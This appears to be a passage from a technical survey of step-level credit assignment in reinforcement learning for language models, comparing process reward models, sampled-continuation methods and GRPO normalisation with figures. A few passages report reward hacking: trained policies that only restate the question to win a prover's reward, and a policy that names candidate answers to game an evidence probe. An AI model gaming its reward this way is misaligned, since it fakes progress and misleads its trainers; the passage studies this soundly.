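Hard and soft labels both measure whether the completer can still succeed, not whether the step is correct. If the completer recovers from a faulty step in 5% of continuations, the step gets a hard label of 1 with probability $1-0.95^N$, which is 19% for 4 continuations and 34% for 8. The researchers checked 160 steps by hand and found that hard labels from a 70-billion-parameter completer were 86% accurate with 4 continuations and less accurate with more. Soft labels improve with more continuations but are noisy with few. At a true success rate of 50%, eight continuations give a standard error of 18 percentage points.

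The final PRMs were trained on about 440,000 solutions, using hard labels based on eight continuations. On 500 MATH problems, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 44.5% when a PRM chose among 256 answers per problem, compared with 40.4% when an ORM chose. A 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 47.0% with a PRM and 45.3% with an ORM.

*Math-Shepherd* also tested training, using PPO with a reward after each step. These scores are for a single answer per problem.

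| Model and test | Before | PPO with an ORM | PPO with step scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 77.9% | 81.8% | 84.1% |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | 28.6% | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, GSM8K | 66.6% | 70.8% | 73.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, MATH | 19.2% | 20.8% | 21.6% |

Step scores beat a learned outcome reward model in all four comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.4 points. This doesn't show that they would beat a program that checks the answer. The paper's highest figures for Mistral, 89.1% and 43.5%, also rely on selecting among 256 answers after training.

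Training also removed the PRM's advantage over taking the most common answer. Before training, choosing Mistral's MATH answers with the PRM gave 37.3% accuracy, compared with 35.1% for the most common answer. After training, the figures were 41.1% and 42.3%. The researchers attribute this change to the original PRM, which they say was no longer good enough for the improved policy.

### Progress as judged by another policy

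A continuation success rate also mixes the value of a step with the value of the position it started from. Suppose one step lowers the chance of success from 60% to 55%, and another raises it from 20% to 40%. The harmful step gets the higher score, 0.55 against 0.40. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that the reward should be the change:

$$A^\mu(s_h,a_h)=Q^\mu(s_h,a_h)-V^\mu(s_h)$$

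Here $a_h$ is the next step after the partial solution $s_h$. $V^\mu$ is the chance that a policy $\mu$, called the prover, would succeed from $s_h$, and $Q^\mu$ is its chance once $a_h$ has been added. A step that only repeats the question should not change the prover's chance of success, so it gets no credit.

During training, each step gets an effective reward of

$$Q^\pi(s_h,a_h)+\alpha A^\mu(s_h,a_h)$$

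where $\pi$ is the policy in training and $\alpha$ sets the weight on progress. The final result of the attempt supplies an estimate of $Q^\pi$.

If the prover is the policy itself, the expression equals $(1+\alpha)Q^\pi-\alpha V^\pi$. The second term depends only on the text before the step, so it is a baseline, and the expected update is the usual one multiplied by $1+\alpha$. The prover must therefore be a different policy to change more than the size of the expected update.

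A stronger prover isn't always better. Setlur and colleagues often use the policy itself, given $K$ tries, as the prover. It succeeds with probability $1-(1-Q^\pi)^K$ if it can recognise a correct answer. The table shows how such provers would score a step that raises the policy's own success rate from 10% to 30%.

| Prover | Success rate before | Success rate after | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
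| The policy, one try | 10% | 30% | +0.20 |
| Best of 4 | 34% | 76% | +0.42 |
| Best of 32 | 97% | nearly 100% | +0.03 |

Giving the prover four tries doubles the difference between its success rates from the two positions, but with 32 tries it nearly always succeeds from either. When the researchers used progress to guide a search for answers with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, a best-of-4 prover worked better than a best-of-2 or best-of-32 prover.

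They also tried rewarding a strong prover's success rate, $Q^\mu$, instead of the change in that rate. The trained policies only rephrased the question and never solved it. A strong prover can still solve the problem after a restatement, so this useless step earned a high reward.

Setlur and colleagues present progress as a kind of potential, but their training method doesn't keep the guarantee of potential-based shaping. If each step also received the progress of every later step, the terms would cancel and leave the final result minus a baseline. Their method gives each step only its own progress, so the bonus can change what the policy learns. Suppose one step gives the policy a 60% chance of success and another gives it 50%, but their progress measured under the prover is −0.1 and +0.2. With $\alpha=1$, the effective rewards are 0.5 and 0.7, so training favours the step that is worse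 for the policy. The paper's theorem addresses this by requiring that the prover's progress values differ clearly between the policy's steps and don't conflict too much with which steps are good for the policy.

In practice, a trained model predicts progress from the text. The researchers used these predictions to train Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on MATH. Accuracy was more than 7 points higher than with outcome rewards alone, and training reached the outcome-only level about six times faster. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both models, even though both policies soon outperformed it.

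The policies trained on progress also kept more variety. With 64 or more tries per problem, the 2-billion-parameter model trained on outcomes was less likely to find a correct answer than the same model before reinforcement learning, while the model trained on progress was more likely to find one than both. This is direct evidence that step scores can improve training. However, the models were small, and the sixfold figure doesn't count the continuations that the researchers sampled beforehand to train the scorer.

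### Scores learned from outcomes

*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui et al., 2025) estimates that labelling steps with continuations takes about ten times as many samples per step as sampling whole responses. That makes it hard to keep a scorer up to date as the policy changes. The paper's method, PRIME, gets step scores from the outcome labels that training already produces.

It builds on *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which uses a language model $\pi_\phi$ as the scorer and compares its probabilities with those of a reference model. The score for a complete response $y$ is

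$$r_\phi(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}=\sum_t\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})}$$

Developers train the total to be high for correct responses and low for wrong ones, then use each term of the sum as its token's score. With $\beta=1$, a token scores +0.69 if the scorer gives it twice the probability that the reference model does.

The label on a single response constrains only the total score. A total of +2 could come entirely from the first half of the response or entirely from the second. The scorer can learn a sensible way to divide the total among steps only by comparing many responses, including some that share a step but have different results. Its next-token probabilities must add up to 1, so it can't favour every continuation at once. But nothing ensures that it favours steps that caused success over steps that merely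 accompany it.

*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* tested such scorers by using them to choose among finished answers to MATH problems. They were useful for this, and adding step labels to their training did not improve them. The scorers are themselves language models, but training them as scorers did not make most of them better at solving problems.

PRIME applies the idea during training, updating the scorer on new attempts as the policy changes. This retraining needs no new labels, which partly answers DeepSeek's objection that developers have to keep retraining a step scorer. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes PRIME as combining returns from the token scores with outcome rewards, using a leave-one-out baseline and no division by the standard deviation.

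Cui and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model and report that reinforcement learning improved performance on several reasoning benchmarks by an average of 15.1%. The trained model beat Qwen's own instruction-tuned version on seven benchmarks with a tenth of the training data. Neither comparison separates the effect of the token scores from that of ordinary outcome rewards.

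### From tokens to turns

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, adapt the method to agents and call it iStar. Their "step" is one turn, including the model's reasoning and its action. They argue that separate scores for every token are too noisy over many turns, so they score the whole turn:

$$r_t=\beta\,\big[\log\pi_\phi(a_t\mid h_t)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a_t\mid h_t)\big]$$

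Here $a_t$ is the turn, and $h_t$ is the task and everything the agent has observed so far. The reference, $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, is a recent copy of the policy, so a positive score means that the scorer assigns the turn a higher probability than that copy does. The scorer learns from pairs of attempts, one better and one worse, using the Direct Preference Optimization objective. It therefore works with any reward that can rank attempts, while PRIME needs pass/fail results.

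iStar normalises the outcome rewards across the group of attempts, separately normalises all the turn scores in the group, and adds the two advantages:

$$A(a_t^i)=A^{E}(\tau_i)+\alpha A^{S}(a_t^i)$$

$A^E$ is the same for every turn of attempt $i$, and $A^S$ varies from turn to turn.

Liu and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, and VisualSokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The average success rate on WebShop over three runs was 77.4% for RLOO, 81.5% for PRIME and 86.5% for RLOO with iStar. On the puzzle, where PRIME wasn't tested, iStar raised RLOO's success rate from 86.3% to 91.7%. These comparisons isolate the effect of the added scores on training, although the researchers reported each run's best validation result. GiGPO, which infers credit from repeated states without a step scorer, reached 84.1% on WebShop, but results varied enough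 between runs that its ranking against iStar is uncertain.

Another experiment varied how the two signals were combined, with one run per variant.

| Method | WebShop success | VisualSokoban success |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome rewards only (RLOO) | 76.6% | 85.9% |
| The puzzle's own step rewards | not applicable | 87.5% |
| Turn scores added to outcome rewards before computing advantages | 81.3% | 88.3% |
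| Scores for tokens instead of turns | 82.0% | 89.1% |
| Full iStar | 89.1% | 93.0% |

Adding the signals as advantages worked much better than adding them as rewards. Liu and colleagues explain that credit should depend on final success, so that the policy can't gain from step rewards alone, but their formula doesn't enforce this. If a failed attempt has an outcome advantage of −0.58 and one of its turns has a turn advantage of +1, the total for that turn with $\alpha=1$ is +0.42, so the turn becomes more likely. A simpler explanation is that normalising the signals separately puts them on the same scale, so neither dominates. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, and the size of the gap is uncertain because the results come from single runs.

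The gains were small on SOTOPIA, a test of social conversations that GPT-4o scored on a scale of 0 to 10. On hard scenarios, scores rose from 7.92 to 8.06 and from 6.68 to 7.16, or by about 2% and 7%. The paper reports these improvements as 14% and 48%.

### Other scorers without human labels

Developers now have many ways to build a scorer without human step labels. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes FreePRM, which assigns provisional step labels based on whether the final answer was right, and SPARE, which generates step labels using a reference solution. The survey also cites the Self-PRM study, which found that reinforcement learning can give a model some ability to score its own reasoning, much as Uesato and colleagues' ORM learned to recognise bad steps.

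PURE, a method that *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* also describes, trains on the lowest step score, so it rates a solution only as highly as its lowest-scoring step. If four steps score 0.99, 0.98, 0.30 and 0.97, their average is 0.81, but the minimum is 0.30. *Math-Shepherd* had already used the minimum to choose among answers. In training, the choice between the minimum and the sum affects how easily a policy can exploit the scorer.

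## The view that credit should be inferred from outcomes

A learned step scorer can be wrong, and the policy may learn to exploit its mistakes. Some researchers therefore keep the final result as the judge and work out each step's share from it. On this view, a step earns credit only by changing the chance that the attempt succeeds:

$$A(s_t,a_t)=V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

Here $V(s)$ is the current policy's chance of success from state $s$, and the only reward is 1 for success at the end.

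PPO's critic is trained to predict the same quantity. The alternatives replace its prediction with something closer to a measurement, although some measure something other than success.

### Sampling new endings from a midpoint

*Math-Shepherd* trained a scorer on the share of sampled endings that reach the right answer. Those shares can also be used directly to estimate $V$.

Suppose the policy succeeds in 3 of 8 endings sampled just before a step and in 6 of 8 sampled just after it. The step's credit is $6/8-3/8=0.375$. Its standard error is

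$$\sqrt{\frac{0.375\times0.625+0.75\times0.25}{8}}\approx0.23$$

so the estimate is only 1.6 standard errors above zero. Halving the error would take 32 endings on each side.

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025), in *VinePPO*, put this estimate in place of PPO's critic. Their method samples eight attempts per question and splits each into steps, mostly at line breaks and punctuation. At every boundary between steps, the current policy writes $K$ new endings $\eta_1,\dots,\eta_K$, and their average score gives the value:

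$$\hat V(s_t)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}R(\eta_k),\qquad \hat A_t=\hat V(s_{t+1})-\hat V(s_t)$$

Every token in a step gets that step's advantage. PPO then updates the policy on the original attempts and discards the new endings. The estimate is unbiased for any $K$, and the usual setting is 9.

### How badly critics rank steps

To see what the critic contributed, Kazemnejad and colleagues estimated the true value of each state from 256 completions. They then checked whether the critic gave the highest value to the best of five possible next steps from the same point in a solution. For most of training, the critic of their 7-billion-parameter DeepSeekMath model did hardly better than random choice, which would be right a fifth of the time.

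This critic was well trained by the usual measure, since its predictions explained 70% to 90% of the variance in the true values across the tasks tested. The two findings are compatible because a critic can explain most of the variance by predicting which problems are hard for the policy, and still be unable to compare two possible next steps in the same problem, as step credit requires.

The critic's errors also grew towards the end of a solution. The researchers suspect that it had memorised common openings and couldn't generalise to the more varied text that followed. Estimates from sampled endings became more accurate there, because the policy's result was less uncertain.

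### What VinePPO gained, and what it cost

VinePPO and PPO used the same settings except for how they estimated values. On MATH, VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy with 9 times fewer updates for a 1.1-billion-parameter model and 2.8 times fewer for a 7-billion-parameter one. Each update took longer (380 seconds against 80 for the small model, 583 against 312 for the large one), but total training time still fell by factors of 3.0 and 1.5. VinePPO also beat GRPO and RLOO with both models on MATH and GSM8K, though by less on GSM8K, which is easier.

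The small model's accuracy rose as the number of endings per boundary increased from 1 to 3 to 9. More endings reduce the error in each step's estimated credit. For example, if the chance of success stays at 50% throughout and a step does nothing, subtracting a perfect baseline from the final score gives that step a typical error of 0.5 in any one attempt. With nine endings at each boundary, the error falls to 0.24. With only one, it rises to 0.71, because the estimate then contains two random results instead of one.

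Estimates based on nine endings are still visibly noisy. In one example from Kazemnejad and colleagues, the model adds $\frac{4+3c}{7}$ and 2. The step that rewrites 2 as $\frac{14}{7}$ gets −0.3, and the step that combines the numerators gets +0.4, though they comment that neither step is meaningfully wrong or insightful. The state after the first step is the state before the second, so both scores depend on the same estimate. If that estimate came out low by chance, the first step would lose credit and the second would gain it.

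The extra sampling grows quickly with length. If a solution has 10 equal steps, sampling nine endings from the start of each step generates about 50 times as many tokens as the solution itself. For a solution with 100 steps of the same size, the ratio is about 450. The VinePPO runs capped responses at 1,024 tokens, and sampling at every step of a 20,000-token proof would be difficult because of the compute required. Later methods therefore sample from only a few points.

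### Resetting to a failed attempt

In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) train on the new endings instead of using them to grade the old attempt. Their algorithm samples attempts at a problem until one fails. It keeps the opening of the failed attempt up to a chosen step, samples four new endings from there, and compares their scores as GRPO would. For this group, it trains only on the tokens in the new endings. Four ordinary attempts from the prompt form a second group, which GRPO treats as usual.

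Random-Reset Policy Optimization (RRPO) picks the reset point at random. Self-Reset Policy Optimization (SRPO) shows the policy its failed attempt, prompts it to identify the first wrong step, and resets to just before that step.

The researchers support the second choice with a theorem about an older algorithm, conservative policy iteration. They call a state improvable if some action there beats the policy's average by at least a set amount. If one state in ten is improvable and a perfect test identifies those states, resetting only to them needs a hundredth of the samples that random resets need and guarantees five times as much improvement per update. These are worst-case guarantees for a single update of an idealised algorithm, and SRPO replaces the perfect test with the policy's own assessment of which states are improvable.

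When a trained 7-billion-parameter model chose where to reset solutions to coding problems, about half of its resets came at or before the step where Claude Opus 4.5 placed the error. The rest came after that step, so the error stayed in the opening. At least one of the four new endings succeeded 28.7% of the time in the first group and 16.3% of the time in the second.

RRPO did about as well as GRPO when the total was held at eight attempts per problem. SRPO had the best score on 7 of 10 benchmarks with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and on 6 of 10 with a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. In a coding test, it reached the same pass rates as GRPO two to three times faster, although training and evaluation used the same problems with different unit tests.

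SRPO doesn't seem to have improved the Qwen model's olympiad mathematics, even though training used 400 olympiad problems. The model scored 25.5% on other olympiad problems after SRPO, 25.0% after GRPO and 26.0% before either. Its largest gain was in physics, where it scored 45.5% after SRPO and 26.9% after GRPO, with a standard deviation of nearly 12 points across SRPO's three runs.

A reset also relies on the policy sometimes finding a better continuation. In the InT experiment, the model hardly ever succeeded when it continued from just before its mistake, so four new continuations would almost always fail too.

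### Using a judge only to choose where to sample

*Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) presents ProVer, a method for agents in which an outside model chooses where to sample. This judge, GPT-5.4-mini by default, works on groups of eight attempts in which one, two or three succeed. It reads the shortest successful attempt, searches the failed ones for a recurring problem, and identifies a stretch of at most four turns in the successful attempt that solved or avoided that problem.

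The algorithm credits the stretch based on outcomes, not the judge's opinion. It restores the environment to its state just before the stretch and samples eight endings, then does the same from just after the stretch. If the success rate is higher after the stretch, the algorithm adds the difference to the GRPO advantage of the stretch's tokens. Otherwise, it leaves their advantage unchanged.

With the numbers from the earlier example, the bonus is 0.375. In a group where two of eight attempts succeeded, each success has an advantage of 0.75 before any bonus (ProVer subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation). Tokens in the chosen stretch would get 1.125 and the rest of that attempt would keep 0.75.

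Jung and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring negative estimates introduces a bias. If a stretch makes no difference and the probability of success is 50% both before and after it, chance alone gives it a positive estimate 40% of the time, and its average bonus is 0.10. The bias always favours turns that the judge picked, so a judge that consistently picks one kind of turn could get that kind reinforced even if it doesn't help.

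The table gives results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulator), WebShop and SearchQA (questions that require searching Wikipedia).

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | SearchQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 93.8% | 45.7% | 40.9% | 60.1% |
| GiGPO | 97.0% | 40.9% | 41.8% | 59.9% |
| Sampling at fixed thirds of each success | 94.3% | 47.5% | 39.9% | 60.6% |
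| ProVer with a randomly chosen stretch | 94.0% | 42.4% | 42.8% | 59.7% |
| ProVer | 98.3% | 47.9% | 47.0% | 64.4% |

Choosing stretches at random brought no overall gain, much like RRPO's random resets. The two studies suggest that when a method samples from only one point, most of the benefit comes from choosing that point well. On SearchQA, 62.5% of the judge's choices had a positive estimate, compared with 19.5% of random ones. The judge didn't need to be especially capable. With a local 9-billion-parameter model as the judge, the method beat GRPO on two of the three tasks, and the full GPT-5.4 did worse as a judge than its smaller version on all three.

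ProVer also beat GRPO runs given the same number of extra attempts. It generated 2% to 17% more text than ordinary GRPO, although each update on SearchQA took 2.25 minutes instead of 1.39.

*ProbePO* (2026) samples endings at a limited number of points, chosen without using rewards, and pulls noisy estimates towards a default. It then moves credit between parts of an attempt while keeping the average advantage per token the same as in GRPO, so giving more credit to one part means giving less to the others. It outperformed GRPO across three models and six benchmarks.

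All these methods assume that a rerun starts from the same situation as the original. For a mathematical solution, the text is nearly the whole situation. For an agent, the developer also has to restore files, web pages and accounts, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible on a live website. Zhang adds that feeding text back to a model doesn't exactly restore its internal state, and recommends running supposedly identical branches several times to see how much they differ anyway.

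### Comparing attempts that reach the same state

Attempts in a group sometimes reach the same environment state without any resetting, and GiGPO makes use of this. As Jung and colleagues describe it, the algorithm collects every turn in the group that began from the same state, calculates the discounted return from each, and compares the returns. It adds the resulting step advantage to the GRPO advantage for the whole attempt.

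Suppose four attempts at a household task reach the same closed fridge. In two of them the agent opens it, and finishes the task 3 turns later in one and 8 turns later in the other. In the remaining two the agent walks away and fails. With an illustrative discount of 0.95 per turn, the returns are 0.86, 0.66, 0 and 0. Subtracting their mean gives +0.48, +0.28, −0.38 and −0.38, so opening the fridge becomes more likely.

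The discount also discourages wandering. If an agent visits the fridge, walks in a circle, returns and then succeeds, its first visit is further from the end and so has a lower return than its second. Its action on the first visit therefore gets less credit.

GiGPO requires a way to recognise repeated states, but no extra attempts. Every attempt at a task begins in the same state, so the first turns are always comparable. Later states recur when an environment has few states and few available actions, as in ALFWorld's rooms or WebShop's product pages. They recur less when agents write free-form search queries, and two agents editing the same program will seldom produce identical files. If no state recurs after the start, most turns get no step credit.

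GiGPO's results have been uneven. In the earlier iStar experiments, it beat RLOO on WebShop by nearly seven points. In the table above, it beat GRPO by three points on ALFWorld but lost to it by nearly five on WebShop, although a 2-billion-parameter model in the same study gained two points on WebShop.

A less visible weakness is that agents can reach the same environment state through different histories. Suppose two shopping agents are on the same product page. One has compared three alternatives and buys the product, while the other has looked at nothing else and goes back to search. If the first succeeds, GiGPO credits the decision to buy, even though the earlier comparison may have made buying sensible. The histories are in the agents' context and influence both the action and the result, so ignoring them when matching states brings back the problem of hidden influences on credit. Matching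 on the full text would remove this problem, but then almost nothing would match beyond the shared openings that GRPO already compares.

### Measuring how much a turn reveals the answer

Search questions in training sets come with known answers, which can be used to test progress with fewer resources. If a page contains useful evidence, a model should assign a higher probability to the right answer after reading it.

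Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, apply this test after every tool call. A frozen copy of the starting model reads the transcript so far and assigns a probability to each token of the known answer. Let $d_k$ be the average negative log-probability after turn $k$, plus a small constant. It is near zero when the model is almost sure of the answer and large when the answer would surprise it. The next turn's credit is

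$$\delta_k=\log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}$$

A turn that cuts $d$ from 0.2 to 0.1 earns 0.69, while one that cuts it from 5.1 to 5.0 earns 0.02. The absolute drop is the same, but the first turn removes half of the remaining uncertainty.

A search may only list links, and the evidence appears when the agent opens one. TRACE therefore gives each turn a weighted average of its own credit and the credit of the next few turns. It adds this average to the ordinary GRPO advantage, and also gives turns near the end an extra share of the outcome.

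The one-step credits telescope, so a chain of useless searches can't raise their total. But they aren't guaranteed to leave the goal unchanged, because the potential isn't zero at the end. An attempt that finds the evidence and then answers wrongly earns more than one that finds nothing. This intentionally gives the policy something to learn when every attempt fails, but it also makes finding evidence a goal in its own right.

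On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of difficult searches over a fixed collection of documents, training with TRACE raised the score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model from 7.2 to 35.6 and that of a 30-billion-parameter one from 8.4 to 42.6. These gains are measured against the same models before TRACE training, and TRACE includes outcome rewards, so the gains don't show how much the turn credit contributed.

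### Scoring the evidence without the agent's words

TRACE's probe reads the whole transcript, including what the agent wrote. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models* that a policy can exploit this by mentioning candidate answers in its reasoning, which may make the right one more predictable even if the search found nothing.

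In their method, ECA, the probe is a frozen snapshot of the current policy that receives only the question and the documents found so far, with duplicates removed. The probe's average log-probability for the known answer is used as a potential $\Phi$. Each search gets credit for the change in $\Phi$ from just before that search to the end of the search phase.

In one of their examples, $\Phi$ is −8 before any search and then −4, −7 and −7 after three searches. The first search found something valuable, the second brought in a distracting document and the third added nothing. From just before each search to the end, $\Phi$ changes by +1, −3 and 0. An alternative version limits each individual change to between −2 and +2 before adding them up. The first two changes, +4 and −3, become +2 and −2, so the first search gets no credit.

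ECA then compares each search with searches at the same position in other attempts. If one attempt in eight finds a useful document and the other seven gain nothing, ordinary group normalisation would give it a normalised score of 2.47 whether the document was slightly or enormously useful, because a larger gain also increases the standard deviation it is divided by. ECA avoids this by splitting the eight attempts into two sets of four and normalising each set with the other's mean and standard deviation. It also gives no positive credit to a search that returns only documents the agent has already seen. The final adjustment is at most 0.2 in either direction and applies only to tokens in search turns, so the outcome alone determines the update for the answer.

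This gave usable credit in more than 97% of groups where every attempt failed. Across seven question-answering benchmarks, it raised the share of exactly correct answers over GRPO by 4.8 percentage points for a 7-billion-parameter model, but by only 1.0 point for a 3-billion-parameter one. The GRPO runs used the same code without the search credit, so the comparison isolates its effect.

Both methods need additional scoring passes but no extra sampled attempts. These passes take much less compute than generating text, and ECA reuses the score when two attempts have found the same documents. Both methods also need a known answer short enough to have one natural wording, which rules out most programming and writing tasks.

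They also assume that a document which makes the answer more predictable has helped the agent. But a page might make the answer more predictable just by mentioning the right name in an irrelevant context. A useful search might also leave the answer no easier to predict. For example, a first search might identify the person whose birthplace the question asks for, but the birthplace stays hard to predict until a second search finds it. ECA credits the first search if the second one happens, but an agent that stops too early gets no credit for a useful first search. If the model already knows the answer, no document can make it much more predictable.

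That last case shows a limit of inferring credit from outcomes alone. *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (2026) examined Search-R1, an agent trained on final answers alone. Training raised its accuracy on all seven benchmarks, but on one of them, Bamboogle, the share of its correct answers that had supporting evidence fell from 84.0% to 42.9%. Outcome rewards encourage finding evidence only as far as evidence improves accuracy, and a model that can answer from memory gains little from it. The credit is correct for the stated goal, but that goal is incomplete if developers want answers with sources. The paper's method therefore checks separately whether the agent found the evidence and whether it answered correctly, and limits the resulting correction to 10% of each token's advantage.

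### Comparing the policy with a better-informed copy

A model usually performs better when its prompt contains help, such as a worked solution, feedback on an earlier try or advice on tactics. Self-distillation uses that help only in training. The policy writes an attempt without it. The same network then rereads the attempt with the help $c$ added to its context, and the change in each token's log-probability becomes a score:

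$$\delta_t=\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t,c)-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)$$

A positive score means that the informed copy assigns the token a higher probability than the policy did. PRIME's token scores have the same form, but PRIME has to train a separate scorer, while this method uses one network for both probabilities.

Used alone, this score rewards the policy for imitating the informed copy. Its average over the policy's own outputs is minus the KL divergence between the two, so it is highest when they agree, whether or not the outputs succeed. If the help is misleading, the policy still learns to behave as if it had read it.

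*AgentOPSD* (Li, 2026) uses the outcome to set the direction of the update and the informed copy only to set its size. The method adds up the token scores in each turn and treats the total as evidence about whether the attempt will succeed. It converts the group's success rate to log-odds and adds each turn's evidence, optionally giving older evidence less weight. A turn's importance is how much it changes the resulting probability.

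Suppose half the group succeeded and three turns have evidence of +1, +1 and −2, with no fading. The estimated chance of success rises from 0.50 to 0.73 and then 0.88, before falling back to 0.50. The changes are therefore +0.23, +0.15 and −0.38. The first two turns have equal evidence, but the second counts for less because the estimate was already high. The algorithm standardises these changes within the attempt and turns them into multipliers. If the multipliers must lie between 0.5 and 1.5, a successful attempt with an advantage of +1 gives its turns +1.43, +1.28 and +0.50. A failed attempt with an advantage of −1 gives them −0.57, −0.72 and −1.50, which puts most of the blame on the third turn.

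These multipliers aren't rewards, because they have no effect without an outcome advantage to multiply. But they can still bias the update, because a turn that the informed copy favours gets more credit in successes and less blame in failures, whether or not it affected the result.

Li tested the method on ALFWorld with two Qwen models. The help was general advice on subgoals and useful actions, retrieved by keyword search from an existing collection.

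| Training | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9% | 12.5% |
| Self-distillation alone | 28.1% | 32.8% |
| GRPO | 75.0% | 81.2% |
| GRPO with self-distillation | 81.2% | 80.4% |
| StepOPSD, which scores each turn separately | 73.4% | 88.4% |
| AgentOPSD | 84.4% | 89.1% |

Imitating the informed copy achieved far less than learning from outcomes. Combining the two worked best, but the evidence for AgentOPSD's way of combining them is mixed. It beat StepOPSD by 11 points with the smaller model but by only 0.7 with the larger. A difference of 0.7 points is less than one game on the 134-game ALFWorld test that Jung and colleagues used. Plain GRPO also had no access to the advice, so some of the gain over it may come from the extra information.

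The method requires one extra scoring pass per attempt but no extra sampling. It can't help when every attempt in a group fails, because the multipliers then apply to advantages of zero.

Its main assumption is that whatever becomes more likely with help is also what the policy should do without it. This probably holds fairly well when the help is general advice about household tasks, but it may not when the help is a complete solution. A copy of the policy that has been given the answer doesn't need to check its work or try an alternative, so it may assign low probability to the steps an uninformed policy needs to find the answer.

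## Whether to divide rewards by their spread

Many methods for assigning finer credit start from a GRPO advantage and adjust it. The size of that advantage depends on whether it is divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Critics say this division makes training pursue the wrong goal, while defenders say it sets a sensible step size. Both sides agree on the algebra, and which is right depends mostly on the kind of reward and on whether tasks compete with each other.

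### Dr. GRPO and the two biases

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that GRPO has two biases. They proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") to remove both.

Dividing by the length of the answer introduces one bias, because it gives each token in a long answer less weight. Training therefore favours shorter answers among the correct ones and longer answers among the wrong ones, so the model learns to write longer answers to problems it can't solve.

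Liu and colleagues argue that the length bias may explain some of the steady growth in answer length during DeepSeek's R1-Zero run. Many took that growth as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its work. Liu and colleagues also found the same division by length in five open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's published formula doesn't include it. They suspect that developers carried it over from pretraining, where every training sequence has the same length and the division does no harm. Dr. GRPO divides by a constant instead, such as the maximum length.

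The other bias comes from dividing by the standard deviation, which gives more weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never gets right. Reinforcement learning code often normalises advantages, but usually across a whole batch, so every question gets the same multiplier.

The main experiment trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH questions, once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO. Answers grew longer under both methods while the reward was rising, but GRPO's kept growing after the rise had slowed. On five benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's, with no loss of accuracy. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model with extra mathematical pretraining showed a similar difference in length. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with Dr. GRPO reached 43.3% on AIME 2024, or 13 of 30 problems, after 27 hours on eight GPUs.

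Dr. GRPO removes the division by response length and the division by the standard deviation of rewards at the same time, so these experiments can't separate their effects. Wrong answers became shorter, as expected from removing the division by length, but this provides little evidence about the effect of dividing by the standard deviation.

### What GRPO maximises with pass/fail rewards

Suppose the policy solves a task with probability $p$. The plain policy gradient moves the weights along $\nabla p$, the direction that raises $p$ fastest. In a very large group, the standard deviation of the 0-or-1 scores is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so GRPO's average update is

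$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt p\,\big)$$

The equality follows from the chain rule, because the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ with respect to $p$ is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. GRPO therefore maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ over tasks, not the average success rate. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) credits this result to Thrampoulidis and colleagues.

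A task's weight is 2 at a success rate of 50%, 4.6 at 5% and 10 at 1%. The formula is symmetric, so a task at 99% also has a weight of 10. Raising one task from 1% to 2% adds about as much to GRPO's objective as raising another from 50% to 54%. If the model can make both gains, the weights don't matter. If it can make only one, the four-point gain raises average accuracy more, but the two are about equal under GRPO's objective.

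These weights don't mean that hard tasks dominate the updates. If $k$ of $G$ attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of $(G-k)/(G\sigma)$ and each failure $-k/(G\sigma)$. Bay and Yearick show that averaging over the group gives an update of exactly

$$g=\sigma\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-),\qquad \sigma=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

where $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the average log-probability gradients of the correct and wrong attempts. Without the division, the multiplier is $\sigma^2$. In a group of eight, $\sigma$ is 0.50 for an even split and 0.33 for a single success. If the difference in gradients has the same size in both cases, the update from a single success is 66% as large as the update from an even split with the division, and 44% as large without it.

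A weight of 10 also requires very large groups. In a group of eight, the smallest non-zero standard deviation is 0.33, so the weight can't exceed 3.0. Averaging over the groups a task is likely to produce shows how much dividing by the standard deviation magnifies that task's expected update, compared with only subtracting the mean.

| Success rate | Very large groups | Groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|
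| 50% | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 5% | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| 1% | 10 | 3.0 |

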